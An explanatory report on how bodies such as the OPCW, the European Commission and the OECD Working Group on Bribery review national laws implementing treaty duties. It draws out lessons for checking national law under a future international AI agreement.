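# How international regimes review the quality of national implementing laws, and how an AI regime could do it

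## What it means to write a treaty duty into national law, and who checks

Treaties bind the states that join them, but many are meant to regulate the conduct of private people and companies, such as manufacturers of toxic chemicals, exporters who bribe foreign officials, and dealers who ship ivory. Such a treaty works only if each state turns its duties into domestic law that its courts and officials can apply to those people and companies. Lawyers call this step transposition, and the resulting statutes and regulations are the state's implementing legislation.

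States write treaty duties into national law unevenly. Some pass no law, others leave out the awkward parts, and others enact everything but enforce little of it. Several international bodies therefore run standing reviews of national laws, in fields from chemical weapons to aviation safety. An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would also depend on national law, because private companies develop the most advanced systems. Its designers would have to decide how to check that law.

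### Why a state's promise does not bind a company

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a state promises never to develop, produce or stockpile chemical weapons. Suppose a company in that state makes sulfur mustard, a blister agent, for a foreign buyer. The company has not broken the Convention, because only states are parties to it. Unless a national statute makes the production a crime, a prosecutor may be able to charge the company's managers only under older laws on poisons or explosives, if any apply.

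Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *National Implementation Measures*, requires each state to prohibit individuals and organisations, such as companies, on its territory from doing anything the Convention forbids the state to do. The state must pass criminal laws to that effect and extend them to its nationals abroad. It must also tell the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Convention, what measures it has taken. The OPCW says national measures matter so much partly because the Convention extends to private chemical firms.

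In some countries the constitution makes a ratified treaty part of national law without a further statute, and a court can then apply a treaty provision directly if it is precise enough. Those countries still need to pass implementing laws. Article VII requires states to legislate but sets no penalties itself, and most legal systems forbid a punishment that no earlier law has laid down. A treaty article also cannot by itself set up a licensing office or give an inspector the right to enter a particular factory. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from a non-profit group that helps states draft such laws, lists what a state needs after ratification: criminal offences, a licensing procedure for listed chemicals and their transfer, a way to collect information from industry for annual declarations, and powers to prosecute offenders and host international inspections. Almost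 all of this requires an agency with a budget and a legal mandate.

European Union (EU) law offers a close parallel. EU regulations apply directly in every member state, without being transposed into national law. But *Transposition of EU legislation into national law* (2026), a manual for national authorities from the European Commission, the EU's executive, says that a regulation may still require a state to repeal conflicting laws, assign national bodies to implement it, and notify the Commission of measures such as sanctions.

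### Four questions about one law

To say that a country "has implemented" a treaty can mean at least four different things. Suppose the country's only relevant provision is a penal code article that punishes anyone who produces or uses poison gas in order to kill.

Does a law exist? It does, and a reviewer interested only in that question can stop there.

A law is complete if it covers every duty in the treaty, and the imaginary penal code article does not. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National implementing legislation*, a checklist for legislators, lists the acts that national law must forbid to any person. Besides production and use, they include developing, acquiring, stockpiling, retaining and transferring chemical weapons. The article omits all five, so a broker who only arranges a sale commits no offence under it.

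Conformity means that the wording of the national law achieves what the treaty requires. The Convention covers chemicals that can cause temporary incapacitation or permanent harm as well as death. A statute that bans production but requires an intent to kill does not conform, because a manufacturer who intended only to blind people would escape it.

The remaining question is effectiveness, meaning whether officials apply the law and whether it produces the intended results. Even if parliament repaired every defect in the text, the country might still have no customs officer able to recognise a precursor chemical and no prosecutor who had ever opened a case.

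These questions call for different evidence. A reviewer can confirm existence from a citation, and completeness by checking the statute against a list of required provisions. Judging conformity takes a lawyer who knows how local courts interpret the statute's wording and whether related statutes fill gaps in it or create new ones. Judging effectiveness takes case files, inspection records, budgets and interviews. Even then the evidence can be ambiguous, since a country with no prosecutions may have no offenders or no investigators.

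The line between completeness and conformity also depends on how finely the reviewer's list divides the treaty's duties. If the list has a separate item for "prohibit transfer", a statute that omits transfer is incomplete. If the list has only one broad item, "prohibit chemical weapons activities", the same statute passes the completeness check, and the gap counts as a fault of wording, which is a conformity problem. Two reviewers with different lists can therefore agree on every fact about a law and still report different completeness scores.

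### How the European Commission names the failures

The EU has the most developed vocabulary for these distinctions because it routinely checks transposition and can take a state to court over it. Its main instrument is the directive, a law that sets a result and a deadline but lets each member state choose the form and method. Member states must then notify the Commission of the national measures that achieve the result.

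The European Commission's *General Statistical Overview* (2022) distinguishes four types of infringement. Failure to notify means that a state has not reported its transposing measures on time. Non-conformity means that the Commission considers national law not to meet the directive's requirements. Incorrect application means that national authorities apply EU law wrongly or not at all. The fourth type covers national laws that conflict with the EU treaties, regulations or decisions, so it does not involve transposition.

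The European Commission's manual treats incomplete transposition as a partial failure to notify. If a state has reported measures for only some of a directive's obligations, the Commission proceeds as it would against a state that had reported nothing. According to the manual, officials first check completeness by comparing the notified measures with every self-standing obligation in each article, paragraph and annex. They generally check conformity only after the completeness stage is over, including any infringement procedure that results from it. A law that passes both checks can still lead to a later case if the state applies the rules badly or passes a new law that contradicts the directive.

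A 2025 case against Romania over the EU directive on single-use plastics involves both kinds of textual fault. According to the European Commission, some provisions of Romanian law had the wrong content, because they widened the exemptions from the ban on certain products, such as beverage stirrers, and did not make producers bear all the costs that the directive assigns to them. The Commission also said that the law contained nothing to encourage sustainable alternatives to single-use plastic for food, which is an omission. Its letter described all these faults together as "not correctly and completely transposed", so even the body that defines the categories does not always separate them in practice.

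Whether a state is accused of failing to notify measures or of notifying inadequate ones affects how soon it can be fined. If it has failed to notify measures, wholly or in part, the EU's Court of Justice can impose a financial penalty in its first judgment. If the dispute is over whether the notified measures are adequate, the Commission must win one case and then, if the state doesn't comply, bring a second before the Court can impose a fine. The Court first used the faster route against Belgium, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt dans l'affaire C-543/17 Commission/Belgique* (2019) reports, ordering it to pay €5,000 a day for leaving part of a directive on high-speed communications networks untransposed. The quicker penalty is defensible because a missing provision is easier to prove than a badly worded one, but it means that a state with a defective law faces less immediate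 pressure than a state whose law omits a provision.

The same judgment requires a state to identify the national provision that transposes each provision of a directive. Many states do this with a correlation table, which sets the directive's articles beside the corresponding national ones. The work is considerable. In 2021, the European Commission recorded several directives for which member states notified an average of more than 13 separate measures each. If a state does not adequately explain how its law matches the directive, the Commission can treat the omission as a failure to notify, regardless of what national law contains.

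The European Commission's manual summarises the rulings on whether a law exists at all. A government circular is generally not enough, because the people it is meant to protect cannot be sure of their rights or rely on them in court. An administrative practice that officials can change at will is not enough either. Existing legislation can be enough if it is clear and guarantees that the directive is fully applied. A state cannot excuse a missing law on the grounds that the regulated activity does not take place on its territory, unless geography makes the rule pointless there. The equivalent excuse in AI would be that a country has no large developer.

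Almost 70% of the European Commission's new infringement procedures in 2025 arose from late transposition, with 370 procedures over 36 directives, according to its *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026). This does not show that badly worded laws are rare, because a missed deadline is immediately apparent, whereas a conformity check starts later and requires a close reading of the national text. Cases closed in 2025 had lasted almost three years on average, and the Commission acknowledges that cases over incorrect transposition and bad application take longer than those over lateness.

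### Who does the checking

International regimes use three kinds of assessor: the state itself, experts from other member states, and a permanent secretariat. Most regimes combine them, and the mix largely determines which of the four questions the assessors can answer.

The OPCW relies heavily on the state's own account. The Convention created the organisation on entering into force in 1997, and all 193 parties are members.

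A government knows its own legal system better than any outsider. Its lawyers know that an old customs act already covers exports, or that the courts read a general penalty clause broadly. But they also have an interest in a favourable review, and sometimes they do not know what their own laws cover. The OPCW Secretariat's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that some states described a less complete set of laws than they had in earlier years. It attributes this partly to poor record-keeping, and some governments mentioned staff turnover and a lack of technical expertise. Self-reporting also yields the least information about the states a reviewer most needs to know about, since most of those with no reported legislation did not answer the Secretariat's 2025 request for an update.

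In peer review, other governments assess a country's implementing law. One example is the Working Group on Bribery of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. The Working Group dates from 1994 and consists of all the parties to the 1997 OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, more than forty countries, several of them outside the OECD. The convention requires them to make it a crime to bribe foreign officials in international business and to take part in the Working Group's monitoring.

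*OECD Anti-Bribery Convention and the Country Monitoring Process* (OECD, 2024) describes reviews in which two countries act as lead examiners and choose the experts, who work with the OECD secretariat. The first phase covers the legal texts. Later phases add visits of a few days, in which the examiners can question magistrates, police and tax officials and hear from companies and civil society. A foreign prosecutor at these meetings can notice that no one present has ever used a statute that looks sound on paper. The examined country may comment on the draft and have its views recorded, but it cannot block the report.

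Peer reviewers can also miss problems. The country under review need not disclose information that its own laws protect, which can prevent examiners from looking at an ongoing investigation. It also has a say in the choice of lead examiners. Every examiner's government will be examined in turn, which may make examiners realistic about what a ministry can manage, or lenient.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) also works by peer review, but no treaty created it. The Group of Seven (G7) large industrial economies set it up in 1989 to combat money laundering, and it now has about forty members, including two regional organisations. Governments commit politically to its 40 Recommendations, which no parliament has ratified as a treaty, and then write them into binding national law. Regional partner bodies apply the same standards and reviews in most of the rest of the world.

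Under the FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* (2022), assessors judge a country's laws separately from their effectiveness, and the country has to demonstrate that its system works. Reviews are infrequent because each one takes a lot of work. The FATF plans a six-year cycle for its current round, after earlier rounds that took ten years on average. A peer review therefore describes a country in detail at one point in time, and it can be outdated for much of the period in which people cite it.

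A permanent secretariat is better placed to monitor national laws between such dates. Its staff apply the same criteria to every state and can compare this year's answer with last year's. The OPCW's Secretariat does this through an online platform, asks about inconsistencies, and reviews the text of a law when a state requests it. But it depends on what governments send. By July 2025, 159 parties had submitted some or all of the relevant texts. When a state does not reply, the Secretariat generally carries its previous status forward, so an old entry can look the same as a new one. OPCW inspectors visit chemical plants to verify declarations about chemicals and do not assess national laws.

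The European Commission has a large legal staff and a court behind it, which is unusual for a secretariat, but it still finds it slow to read national laws. It announced a pilot project in its 2026 rulebook paper to use AI tools in checking national measures, with human officials still making the assessment. It relies on outsiders for evidence of how laws work in practice. In 2021 it handled 4,398 complaints from citizens, companies and others, and took 117 of them further, into a formal procedure or the informal dialogue that can precede one. Most of the rest revealed no breach of EU law or did not qualify as complaints. A secretariat that reads only what governments submit would have little chance of learning about those 117.

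## Checking that a law covers every item: chemical weapons legislation

The OPCW's Secretariat is in roughly that position. It mainly checks whether each national law has a provision for every item on an agreed list, and its annual results give a good idea of what this kind of check can find with little else to support it.

### What the law has to contain

Article VII requires states to prohibit and punish violations of the Convention, to give one another legal assistance, and to set up a National Authority, the office that deals with the OPCW and other parties. Article VI more broadly requires each state to ensure that toxic chemicals and their precursors are used only for permitted purposes on its territory. An annex to the Convention sorts the most important substances into three Schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as sarin, and close precursors with almost no peaceful use.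 Schedule 2 contains chemicals that industry makes in modest quantities, and Schedule 3 contains less risky ones that it makes in bulk, such as phosgene.

A reviewer could not score a statute against these articles without first deciding what a complete one looks like. In 2013 the parties agreed on a list of seven initial measures, which replaced criteria they considered obsolete and ineffective. The OPCW describes the seven as the minimum for a state that has neither chemical weapons nor chemical plants to declare. National law must:

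- define the Convention's main terms;
- control toxic and scheduled chemicals, and provide for reports on imports and exports of the scheduled ones;
- prohibit people and companies from doing what the Convention prohibits states from doing;
- set penalties for violations;
- apply the criminal provisions to the state's nationals abroad;
- give ministries a legal basis for issuing detailed regulations;
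- establish a National Authority.

The Secretariat checks whether a law defines four terms: chemical weapons, toxic chemicals, precursors, and purposes not prohibited. These definitions matter because the Convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone holds it for a purpose that is not prohibited, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore lawful in a waterworks but not in an artillery shell. If a statute leaves out the purposes that are not prohibited, a court may have no clear way to decide whether someone holding chlorine has broken the law.

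Controlling chemicals also requires reporting rules and export controls, in addition to a ban. A government has to notify the OPCW of Schedule 1 transfers in advance and declare each year's transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, so its law must make companies supply this information and penalise those that do not. With some exceptions, the law must also stop companies from exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to a state outside the Convention without an assurance about their use.

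In *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a joint statement by non-governmental groups, Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues (2025) told the parties' annual Conference that every state is required to adopt the initial measures. But Article VII does not list these measures. The parties drew up the list, and the number of laws counted as complete depends on it.

States that have chemical weapons or declarable plants need additional measures, which vary with their circumstances. Their law must require licences for facilities that produce Schedule 1 chemicals and make companies report what they produce. It must give OPCW inspectors access to plants, including during a challenge inspection, which one state can request if it suspects another of violating the convention. It must require plant operators and staff to support the inspectors, and protect confidential information.

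### The yearly round

Each spring the Secretariat sends every party a diplomatic note with two tables to fill in, one for initial measures and one for additional measures. In 2025 it sent the note on 17 March, and 40% of the submissions came through the online platform.

After asking states about any differences from their earlier answers, Secretariat staff sort them into three groups: those whose legislation covers all the initial measures, those whose legislation covers some of them, and those with no legislation. Staff also record whether each state has a draft law in progress. The count closes on 31 July, and the results go to the OPCW's Executive Council in October and to the Conference of all the parties in November. The secretariat of CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, also sorts national laws into three categories.

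The sorting requires some legal judgement. Some states put their chemical weapons offences in a general penal code, where treaty definitions do not fit. Others have a clause that gives terms in treaties the same meaning in domestic law. If a law has neither the definitions nor such a clause, the Secretariat asks the government how its legal system treats treaty definitions and then decides. A mechanical check for definitions would mark all these states down, some of them wrongly.

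The Secretariat reads the statutes themselves closely much less often. In the year to July 2025, it examined texts submitted by six states provision by provision, and some of those texts were still drafts. For most other states, the result is based on the table that the government filled in.

### From appeals to an annual record

The OPCW had no yearly count at first. By October 2003, six years after the Convention took effect, about 60% of the parties had reported on their national measures, and about a third said their legislation covered all the key areas, according to *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025). That month the Conference adopted an action plan and asked states to send the full text of their laws and regulations. It passed further decisions on the subject in 2004, 2005, 2007 and 2008.

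In 2009 the Conference invited the Secretariat to report every year on the status of implementation. The results became comparable from year to year only after the parties adopted the initial measures in 2013. That year, 107 states, or 57% of the parties, had laws that covered all of these measures. The share in 2003 was one third, but the criteria were different then, so the comparison is rough. Still, a rise of that size probably reflects new laws as well as better reporting.

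Governments took longer to get into the habit of replying. Only 53 replied in each of 2014 and 2015. The OPCW received 140 replies in 2024, the highest number so far, and 136 in 2025.

### What the count shows

By 31 July 2025, 166 of the 193 parties had reported implementing legislation. Laws in 130 of them covered all the initial measures, and laws in the other 36 covered some. The remaining 27 parties had no legislation or had not reported any.

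| Number of states | 2013 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation reported | 142 | 164 | 166 |
| Covers all initial measures | 107 | 128 | 130 |
| Covers some initial measures | 35 | 36 | 36 |
| No legislation, or none reported | 47 | 29 | 27 |

The number of complete laws rose by 23 in 12 years, or a little under two a year. At that pace, the remaining 63 states would need about 33 years, until the late 2050s. This projection is crude, because the remaining states may be those with the least capacity or interest, in which case progress will slow. However, 59 of the 63 have told the Secretariat that they have a draft law.

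A draft is weak evidence that a statute will follow, though. Some states say their drafts have been stuck for years. The Gambia, the Niger and Somalia have dropped theirs and plan to start again. Equatorial Guinea's entry still records a draft under development and consideration, but it was last updated in 2007.

An upgrade also does not prove that a state has passed a new law. The Philippines and Samoa moved into the top group in 2025 after the Secretariat considered their latest submissions and reviewed what it knew of their legal frameworks. The OPCW does not say whether either country had just passed a law. Some of the progress since 2013 may therefore reflect better reporting rather than new legislation.

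The regional differences are large. The top group includes all 23 parties in Eastern Europe and 26 of the 29 Western European and other states, but only 38 of 56 parties in Asia, 18 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 25 of 52 in Africa.

Three groups are too few to show which provisions are missing. A state that lacks only one reporting rule is in the same group as a state whose only provision is a penal code article on poison gas. According to the OPCW's item-by-item figures, 153 states have fully prohibited what Article I of the Convention prohibits, including the development, production and use of chemical weapons, and 150 have full penalties for breaking those prohibitions. At least 23 states outside the top group therefore have the central ban but don't fully cover another item, which may be the reporting of Schedule 1 transfers (fully covered by 136 states) or the extension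 of the criminal law to nationals abroad (fully covered by 132).

By the same figures, 40 parties have not reported a full ban, 28 years after the Convention took effect. If the concern is that a private weapons maker could find a safe haven, those 40 matter more than the 63 with incomplete laws.

All the parties except Somalia have a National Authority, which is one of the seven measures. Far more states have taken this measure than any of the other six, probably because a government can usually designate an office without going to parliament.

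The figures for the additional measures are much less reliable. The Secretariat counts 126 states with at least one of them, but this is not a compliance rate, because the total includes states that have reported no declarable plants, and some states with plants have reported no measures. The total also conflicts with the same overview's count of 159 states with measures for the initial declaration of industrial facilities, which is itself one of the additional measures. In 2013 the count for that item was 177, although only 142 states had reported any legislation. The Secretariat may have been counting states that had filed declarations, whether or not their law required companies to supply the data. It acknowledges that discrepancies persist in this area.

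### What governments leave out

In 2025, only 9 of the 27 states with no reported legislation answered the Secretariat's request, down from 14 of 29 a year earlier. Nine parties have never made a submission on their national measures. The label "no legislation" covers both governments that know they have no law and governments that have said nothing, and the two groups need different treatment.

The problem in the top group is old information. The Secretariat gives the year of each state's last update, and for at least seven states with supposedly complete laws, that year is 2015 or earlier. The last updates for Kiribati and Niue date from 2010, for the Comoros from 2011 and for Lesotho from 2012, all before the parties had agreed on the initial measures. Presumably the Secretariat reclassified these states under the new criteria using information it already had. It may have done so correctly,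 but judging by the dates, none of the four governments has confirmed the result.

The Secretariat also lacks many of the texts. At least seven of the 166 states with reported legislation have never sent it a copy of any law, and others have sent only some of their laws. Anyone outside those governments can check the answers only by finding the missing laws elsewhere.

Many of the errors are probably unintentional. Several governments have told the Secretariat that they have no full overview of their own laws on chemical weapons. The relevant provisions may be scattered across a penal code, a customs act and industrial regulations, and the ministries responsible do not always tell the National Authority when they change them. This helps explain why some states have reported less than in earlier years. Some of these states amended their answers when the Secretariat queried them, but either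 the old answer or the new one may have been wrong.

Comparing a government's answers over time reveals contradictions between them, but not a mistake repeated every year, and it gives no information about the law's wording. If a statute bans production only with intent to kill, an official can still report in good faith that the law prohibits production, and the Secretariat will find nothing odd in the table.

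### When the list of chemicals changes

In November 2019 the Conference added new entries to Schedule 1, including Novichok-type nerve agents, which attackers had used in Salisbury, England, the year before. These were the first changes to the Schedules since the Convention took effect.

A change of this kind takes effect without each state having to ratify it. The OPCW's Director-General notified the parties on 10 December 2019, and the additions became binding on all of them 180 days later, on 7 June 2020. By 31 July 2025, more than five years later, the Secretariat knew of only 82 states (43%) in which the additions had taken effect in national law, either through an amendment or automatically. Another 12 were amending their laws. The other 99 had not acted or had not told the Secretariat what they had done.

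Those 99 include all 27 states with no reported legislation, which have nothing to amend. The other 72 have some law on chemical weapons, which may still rely on the old list.

How quickly a national law catches up with changes to the Schedules depends on how it identifies the chemicals. The Secretariat found that national laws refer to the Schedules in at least four ways. It does not say which of these update automatically, but ordinary principles of legal drafting allow a reasonable guess.

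| How national law identifies the chemicals | What has to happen after a change |
|---|---|
| The statute reproduces the Schedules in an annex | Parliament normally has to amend the statute |
| A regulation or administrative directive reproduces them | A minister or agency has to issue a new version |
| A national control list of chemicals or dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) includes them | The agency that keeps the list has to revise it |
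| The law refers directly to the Schedules in the Convention's annex | Nothing, if the reference means the Schedules as amended from time to time |

A national law can follow changes to the Convention's Schedules automatically only if it refers to them directly. Even then, a court may read "Schedule 1 of the Convention" to mean the Schedule as it stood when parliament passed the law. Some constitutions also limit how far an international body's decision can widen a criminal offence without a national act, because people must be able to find out from published law what is forbidden. Drafters can refer to the Schedules "as amended" and require a ministry to publish the current list.

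Novichok agents usually remain banned as weapons even if a country's list of controlled chemicals is outdated. If national law follows the Convention's definition, it covers any toxic chemical held for a prohibited purpose, whether or not it appears in a Schedule. But an outdated list weakens the controls that apply before anyone can prove a purpose. A laboratory might make a small amount of a Novichok agent without the licence that Schedule 1 production requires, and a company might ship some abroad without the government having to give advance notice. In a country whose law defines chemical weapons only by a list, the ban itself would not cover Novichok agents until they were added.

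The Secretariat's three groups do not reflect this. Even if all 82 states known to have given effect to the additions were in the top group, that would leave 48 of its 130 members not known to have done so. In Eastern Europe, where every state is in the top group, only 12 of 23 are known to have done so. A state can therefore count as having a complete law while controlling only the chemicals that negotiators listed in the early 1990s. The Schedules have been revised once in more than 20 years. An AI agreement that relied on computing thresholds or lists of dangerous capabilities would need revising far more often, so its reviewers would have to check how each national law incorporates changes.

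### A grade, or a way to direct help?

The OPCW can reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing to the purpose of the annual count. When the parties reviewed the Convention in 2013, they asked the Secretariat for an analysis that would track progress and help it design assistance for particular states, not for a ranking. A rough and partly outdated table may be good enough for that. If the Secretariat wrongly lists a state's legislation as incomplete, the state receives an unnecessary offer of help.

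The Secretariat gives states substantial help. In the year to July 2025, it followed its written comments on the draft laws of Sao Tome and Principe and Namibia with sessions in which its staff and national delegates worked through the gaps. It brought 23 African states without complete laws to a regional conference, where role-play exercises showed delegates how a missing statute could affect a prosecution. It invited a delegation from the Marshall Islands, including three parliamentarians, to its headquarters to discuss their bill. It also supports a mentoring programme in which experienced National Authorities advise others. India's advised Kenya's, and Malaysia's advised Sri Lanka's.

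The causes that the Secretariat identifies also suit an approach without penalties, because penalties would fix few of them. They include elections that replace the officials who understood the subject, poor coordination between ministries, staff turnover and a shortage of people who can draft such a law. The absence of penalties may also make governments more candid. A ministry that expected to lose money or standing over its answer would have less reason to admit that its law is less complete than it had claimed.

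But even to direct help, the Secretariat needs to know where it is needed, and most of the states with no reported legislation do not reply. Mistakenly rating a state's law as complete also does harm. The Secretariat concentrates its consultations on states with incomplete laws, so the state may never hear from the lawyers who could find the fault. The OPCW also publishes every state's category by name, so the category works as a grade whatever its purpose, and other governments may rely on it.

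It is also hard to tell how much the assistance achieves. The OPCW says that tailoring its help has improved national implementation, and the number of complete laws has grown. But it does not compare states that received help with similar states that did not, and some of the growth may come from better reporting.

Assistance does little for a government that could legislate but has not made it a priority. The three states in the Western group with incomplete laws, Andorra, Iceland and San Marino, are small but not poor, and the Secretariat describes their difficulty as one of priorities. It can advise them on how to argue for a bill at home, but it has no equivalent of the FATF's grey list to put pressure on their parliaments to act quickly.

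## Judging whether the wording meets the treaty: OECD anti-bribery reviews

A statute can pass the OPCW's count even if it bans the required acts in faulty wording. The OECD's Working Group on Bribery looks for such faults. Experts from its member governments read one another's laws and ask whether a prosecutor could use them to convict everyone the Anti-Bribery Convention targets. They publish findings and recommendations rather than scores.

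### Why states may use their own words

Article 1 of the Convention requires states to make it a crime to intentionally offer, promise or give an undue advantage, monetary or otherwise, to a foreign public official. The advantage may pass directly or through an intermediary, and it may benefit the official or someone else. The briber's purpose must be to get the official to act, or refrain from acting, in relation to official duties, so that the briber wins or keeps business or gains some other improper advantage. Foreign public officials include legislators, judges and administrators, people who exercise a public function for a foreign country (for instance in a state-owned enterprise), and officials of public international organisations.

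Article 2 requires each state to make companies liable too, "in accordance with its legal principles". States whose legal systems do not hold companies criminally responsible for anything may use civil or administrative penalties, provided that they are effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Under Article 4, on jurisdiction, a state that prosecutes its nationals for other crimes committed abroad must apply the same principles to foreign bribery. Article 5 forbids authorities to let the national economic interest, relations with another state or the identity of the suspect influence a case.

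States need not copy any of this wording. The official commentary on the Convention, reproduced in Pieth (2014), describes the aim as "functional equivalence" among the parties' measures, without requiring uniformity or changes to the fundamental principles of a party's legal system. Canada, for example, combined the Convention's wording with wording already in its Criminal Code, according to Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada.

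The commentary also allows a national offence to be worded differently from the Convention, as long as the prosecutor does not have to prove anything beyond what the Convention's definition would require. The commentary's example is a law against bribing agents in general, which could comply without mentioning foreign officials. The Working Group applied this test to British law in 2002 in an OECD *Review of Implementation of the Convention and 1997 Recommendation*.

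Under that test, a checklist can lead a reviewer to reject an adequate law or accept an inadequate one. A reviewer who searched for the words "foreign public official" would reject a general law on agents that might be adequate. The reviewer would also accept a law that contains every element of the Convention's definition but excuses anyone who reasonably thought the payment was legal, even though prosecutors could convict fewer people under it. Reviewers therefore have to work out what a prosecutor would need to prove in court, which often depends on precedent as much as on the text.

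### How a review runs

A review begins with a questionnaire, in which the government must describe everything in its legal system that bears on the offence, including precedents, other treaties and the constitution, because these may fill a gap in the statute. The Secretariat circulates the reply to all members and asks for more information if it is incomplete.

Canada and France were the lead examiners for a 2008 review of the United Kingdom (UK). Canada sent two government lawyers and a police inspector. France sent a judge, a magistrate from its corruption prevention service and an official from its economy ministry. The examiners and four OECD staff spent three days in London. Visits of this kind begin only in Phase 2.

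The examiners and the Secretariat then draft a report. Under the current procedure, set out in the OECD's Phase 4 guide (2023), the whole Working Group reads the draft three times, with smaller break-away sessions in between. It adopts the report by "consensus minus one", so every member except the reviewed country has to agree, and an ally could in principle still block the report on that country's behalf. The OECD publishes the report with a press release. Within 24 months the government must report in writing what it has done about the recommendations, and the Group draws its own conclusions from that account.

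If a country has not implemented the Convention adequately, the Group can repeat a phase. It calls the first repeat "bis" and the second "ter". The OECD describes the successive phases as follows:

| Phase | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Whether the legal texts meet the Convention's standard |
| Phase 2 | Whether the country has the structures to enforce those laws, and how it applies them |
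| Phase 3, from 2009 | Progress on the weaknesses found in Phase 2, changes in the law, and enforcement results |
| Phase 4, from 2016 | Enforcement results, outstanding Phase 3 recommendations, and each country's particular difficulties |

Reviewers can still return to the text of the law in later phases. Under the Phase 4 guide, the Secretariat should make sure that reports cover issues that earlier reviewers overlooked and standards that the Group has developed since the last review. A law can therefore pass one review and fail the next without changing. This lets reviewers correct Phase 1 mistakes that would otherwise become permanent, though it may look unfair to the country concerned.

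The Working Group had not finished designing Phase 5 by August 2026. In April and May, 99 stakeholders answered a survey, and 48 took part in a consultation on 24 June (OECD, 2026). Bonucci, a former OECD legal director, and Daniel, a Brazilian lawyer, both took part in the consultation. In *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle* (2026), they expected a decision over the following months. The Group was still adopting Phase 4 follow-up reports in June and will next meet from 8 to 11 December 2026.

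Bonucci and Daniel argue that Phase 5 should concentrate on enforcement, because most parties now have laws broadly consistent with the Convention and reading statutes yields less than it used to. That is a reasonable priority for a convention concluded in 1997, but a new regime would start with laws that no one had yet reviewed.

### Faults in the early statutes

Some parties had no specific offence of foreign bribery when they joined. Brazil ratified the Convention in June 2000 and added the offence to its Penal Code two years later, according to its entry in the OECD's *Steps Taken and Planned Future Actions by Participating Countries* (2005), a collection of governments' own accounts. More often, the problem was a flaw in an existing law.

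The definition of an official is a common difficulty. A legislature that builds on a bribery offence written for its own officials can carry the gaps in that offence over to foreign officials. Austria's implementing law took effect in October 1998, but in July 2005 the government acknowledged that it still had to legislate on bribing legislators. A company that paid a foreign member of parliament to support a contract might have escaped the law.

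Austria also had no law on the liability of companies, and a bill was still on its way to parliament. Company liability tends to need a separate statute because it can change a basic principle of criminal law. In 1999 Belgium passed one act that revised bribery provisions dating largely from 1867 and another that made companies criminally liable.

An added defence is harder to spot, because the offence itself may look complete. In 2007 the Law Commission, an independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, proposed a defence for people who reasonably believed that the law required them to pay. The Convention's commentary makes an exception only where the written law of the official's country, including its case law, permits or requires the payment, so a mistaken belief is not enough. The Commission also suggested a defence for someone who used an intermediary and was reasonably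 trying to prevent harm. The Canadian and French examiners pointed out that this might cover a bribe paid to save a contract and the jobs that depended on it.

Argentina corrected its foreign bribery offence fairly quickly. It had made foreign bribery a crime in November 1999, but wrote the offence to match a different treaty, the Inter-American Convention against Corruption. It ratified the OECD Convention in February 2001. The Working Group recommended changes in Phase 1, and Argentina amended the definition of the offence in December 2003 through Law 25.825. A reviewer who checked only whether Argentina had a law against foreign bribery would have seen no need for the amendment.

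The evidence that the review caused the amendment is the Argentine government's statement that it was following the Group's recommendations. The timing fits, and the government had little to gain by crediting foreign reviewers for the change. Even after the amendment, the implementing laws that Argentina listed in June 2004 included nothing on company liability.

### The United Kingdom: from the 1906 Act to the Bribery Act

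The UK does not ratify a treaty until it considers its law ready, so by ratifying the Convention in December 1998 it was in effect claiming that it already complied. In July 1999, a trade minister told Parliament that the Convention created no new obligations for British companies (Hansard 1999).

The government relied on the Prevention of Corruption Act 1906 and on the judge-made offence of bribing a person in public office. The 1906 Act punishes anyone who corruptly gives a benefit to an "agent", meaning a person who works or acts for someone else. It names several kinds of British public servant as agents but does not mention foreign ones. British officials appealed to functional equivalence, since the commentary expressly allows for a general law on agents. They also had a precedent from 1989, when the Court of Appeal upheld a conviction that treated an agent of the Irish government as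 an agent under the Act, in a case about the corrupt supply of Irish passports.

In December 1999, in its first *Review of Implementation of the Convention and 1997 Recommendation* on the UK, the OECD Working Group wrote that it was "not in a position to determine" that British law complied. The passport appeal had concerned jurisdiction, and the Group did not find the case law clear enough. The judge-made offence had apparently never been used against someone for bribing a foreign official. Whether the 1906 Act applied depended entirely on how a future court might rule. A person convicted on a new reading of the Act could also invoke the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids punishment for something that was not a crime at the time.

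The doubt also affected other duties, because British rules on money laundering, extradition and the tax treatment of bribes all depended on whether the payment was a crime under British law. The Group also objected that the 1906 Act did not cover members of the British Parliament or judges acting in their official capacity. British officials replied that it might cover foreign legislators and judges, depending on their status under their own countries' constitutions. But the Convention defines "official" itself so that the meaning does not vary from country to country. British courts also could not try a British national for a bribe paid wholly abroad.

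Parliament amended the law in December 2001, in an anti-terrorism act passed after the attacks of 11 September. The existing offences now applied even if the official had no connection with the UK, and prosecutors could charge British nationals and companies for bribery committed entirely overseas. The House of Lords considered adding the Convention's definition of an official, but the proposal was dropped after the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, gave an assurance that the bill already covered every category of official.

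The Group repeated Phase 1 in October 2002 and concluded that British law "now addresses the requirements set forth in the Convention". It also warned that some areas remained uncertain and asked for a comprehensive new statute as soon as possible. The old laws described the bribe in three different ways, and the 1906 Act did not state whether a benefit to a third party counted.

No new statute followed for eight years. The government published a draft bill in March 2003 and abandoned it in December 2005, after sharp criticism from a parliamentary committee. Meanwhile, a serious problem had emerged with the concept of an agent. An agent who takes a payment with the employer's consent has not betrayed the employer, so consent might be a defence. If the official works for a ruling family that approves the payment, a prosecutor might have no case.

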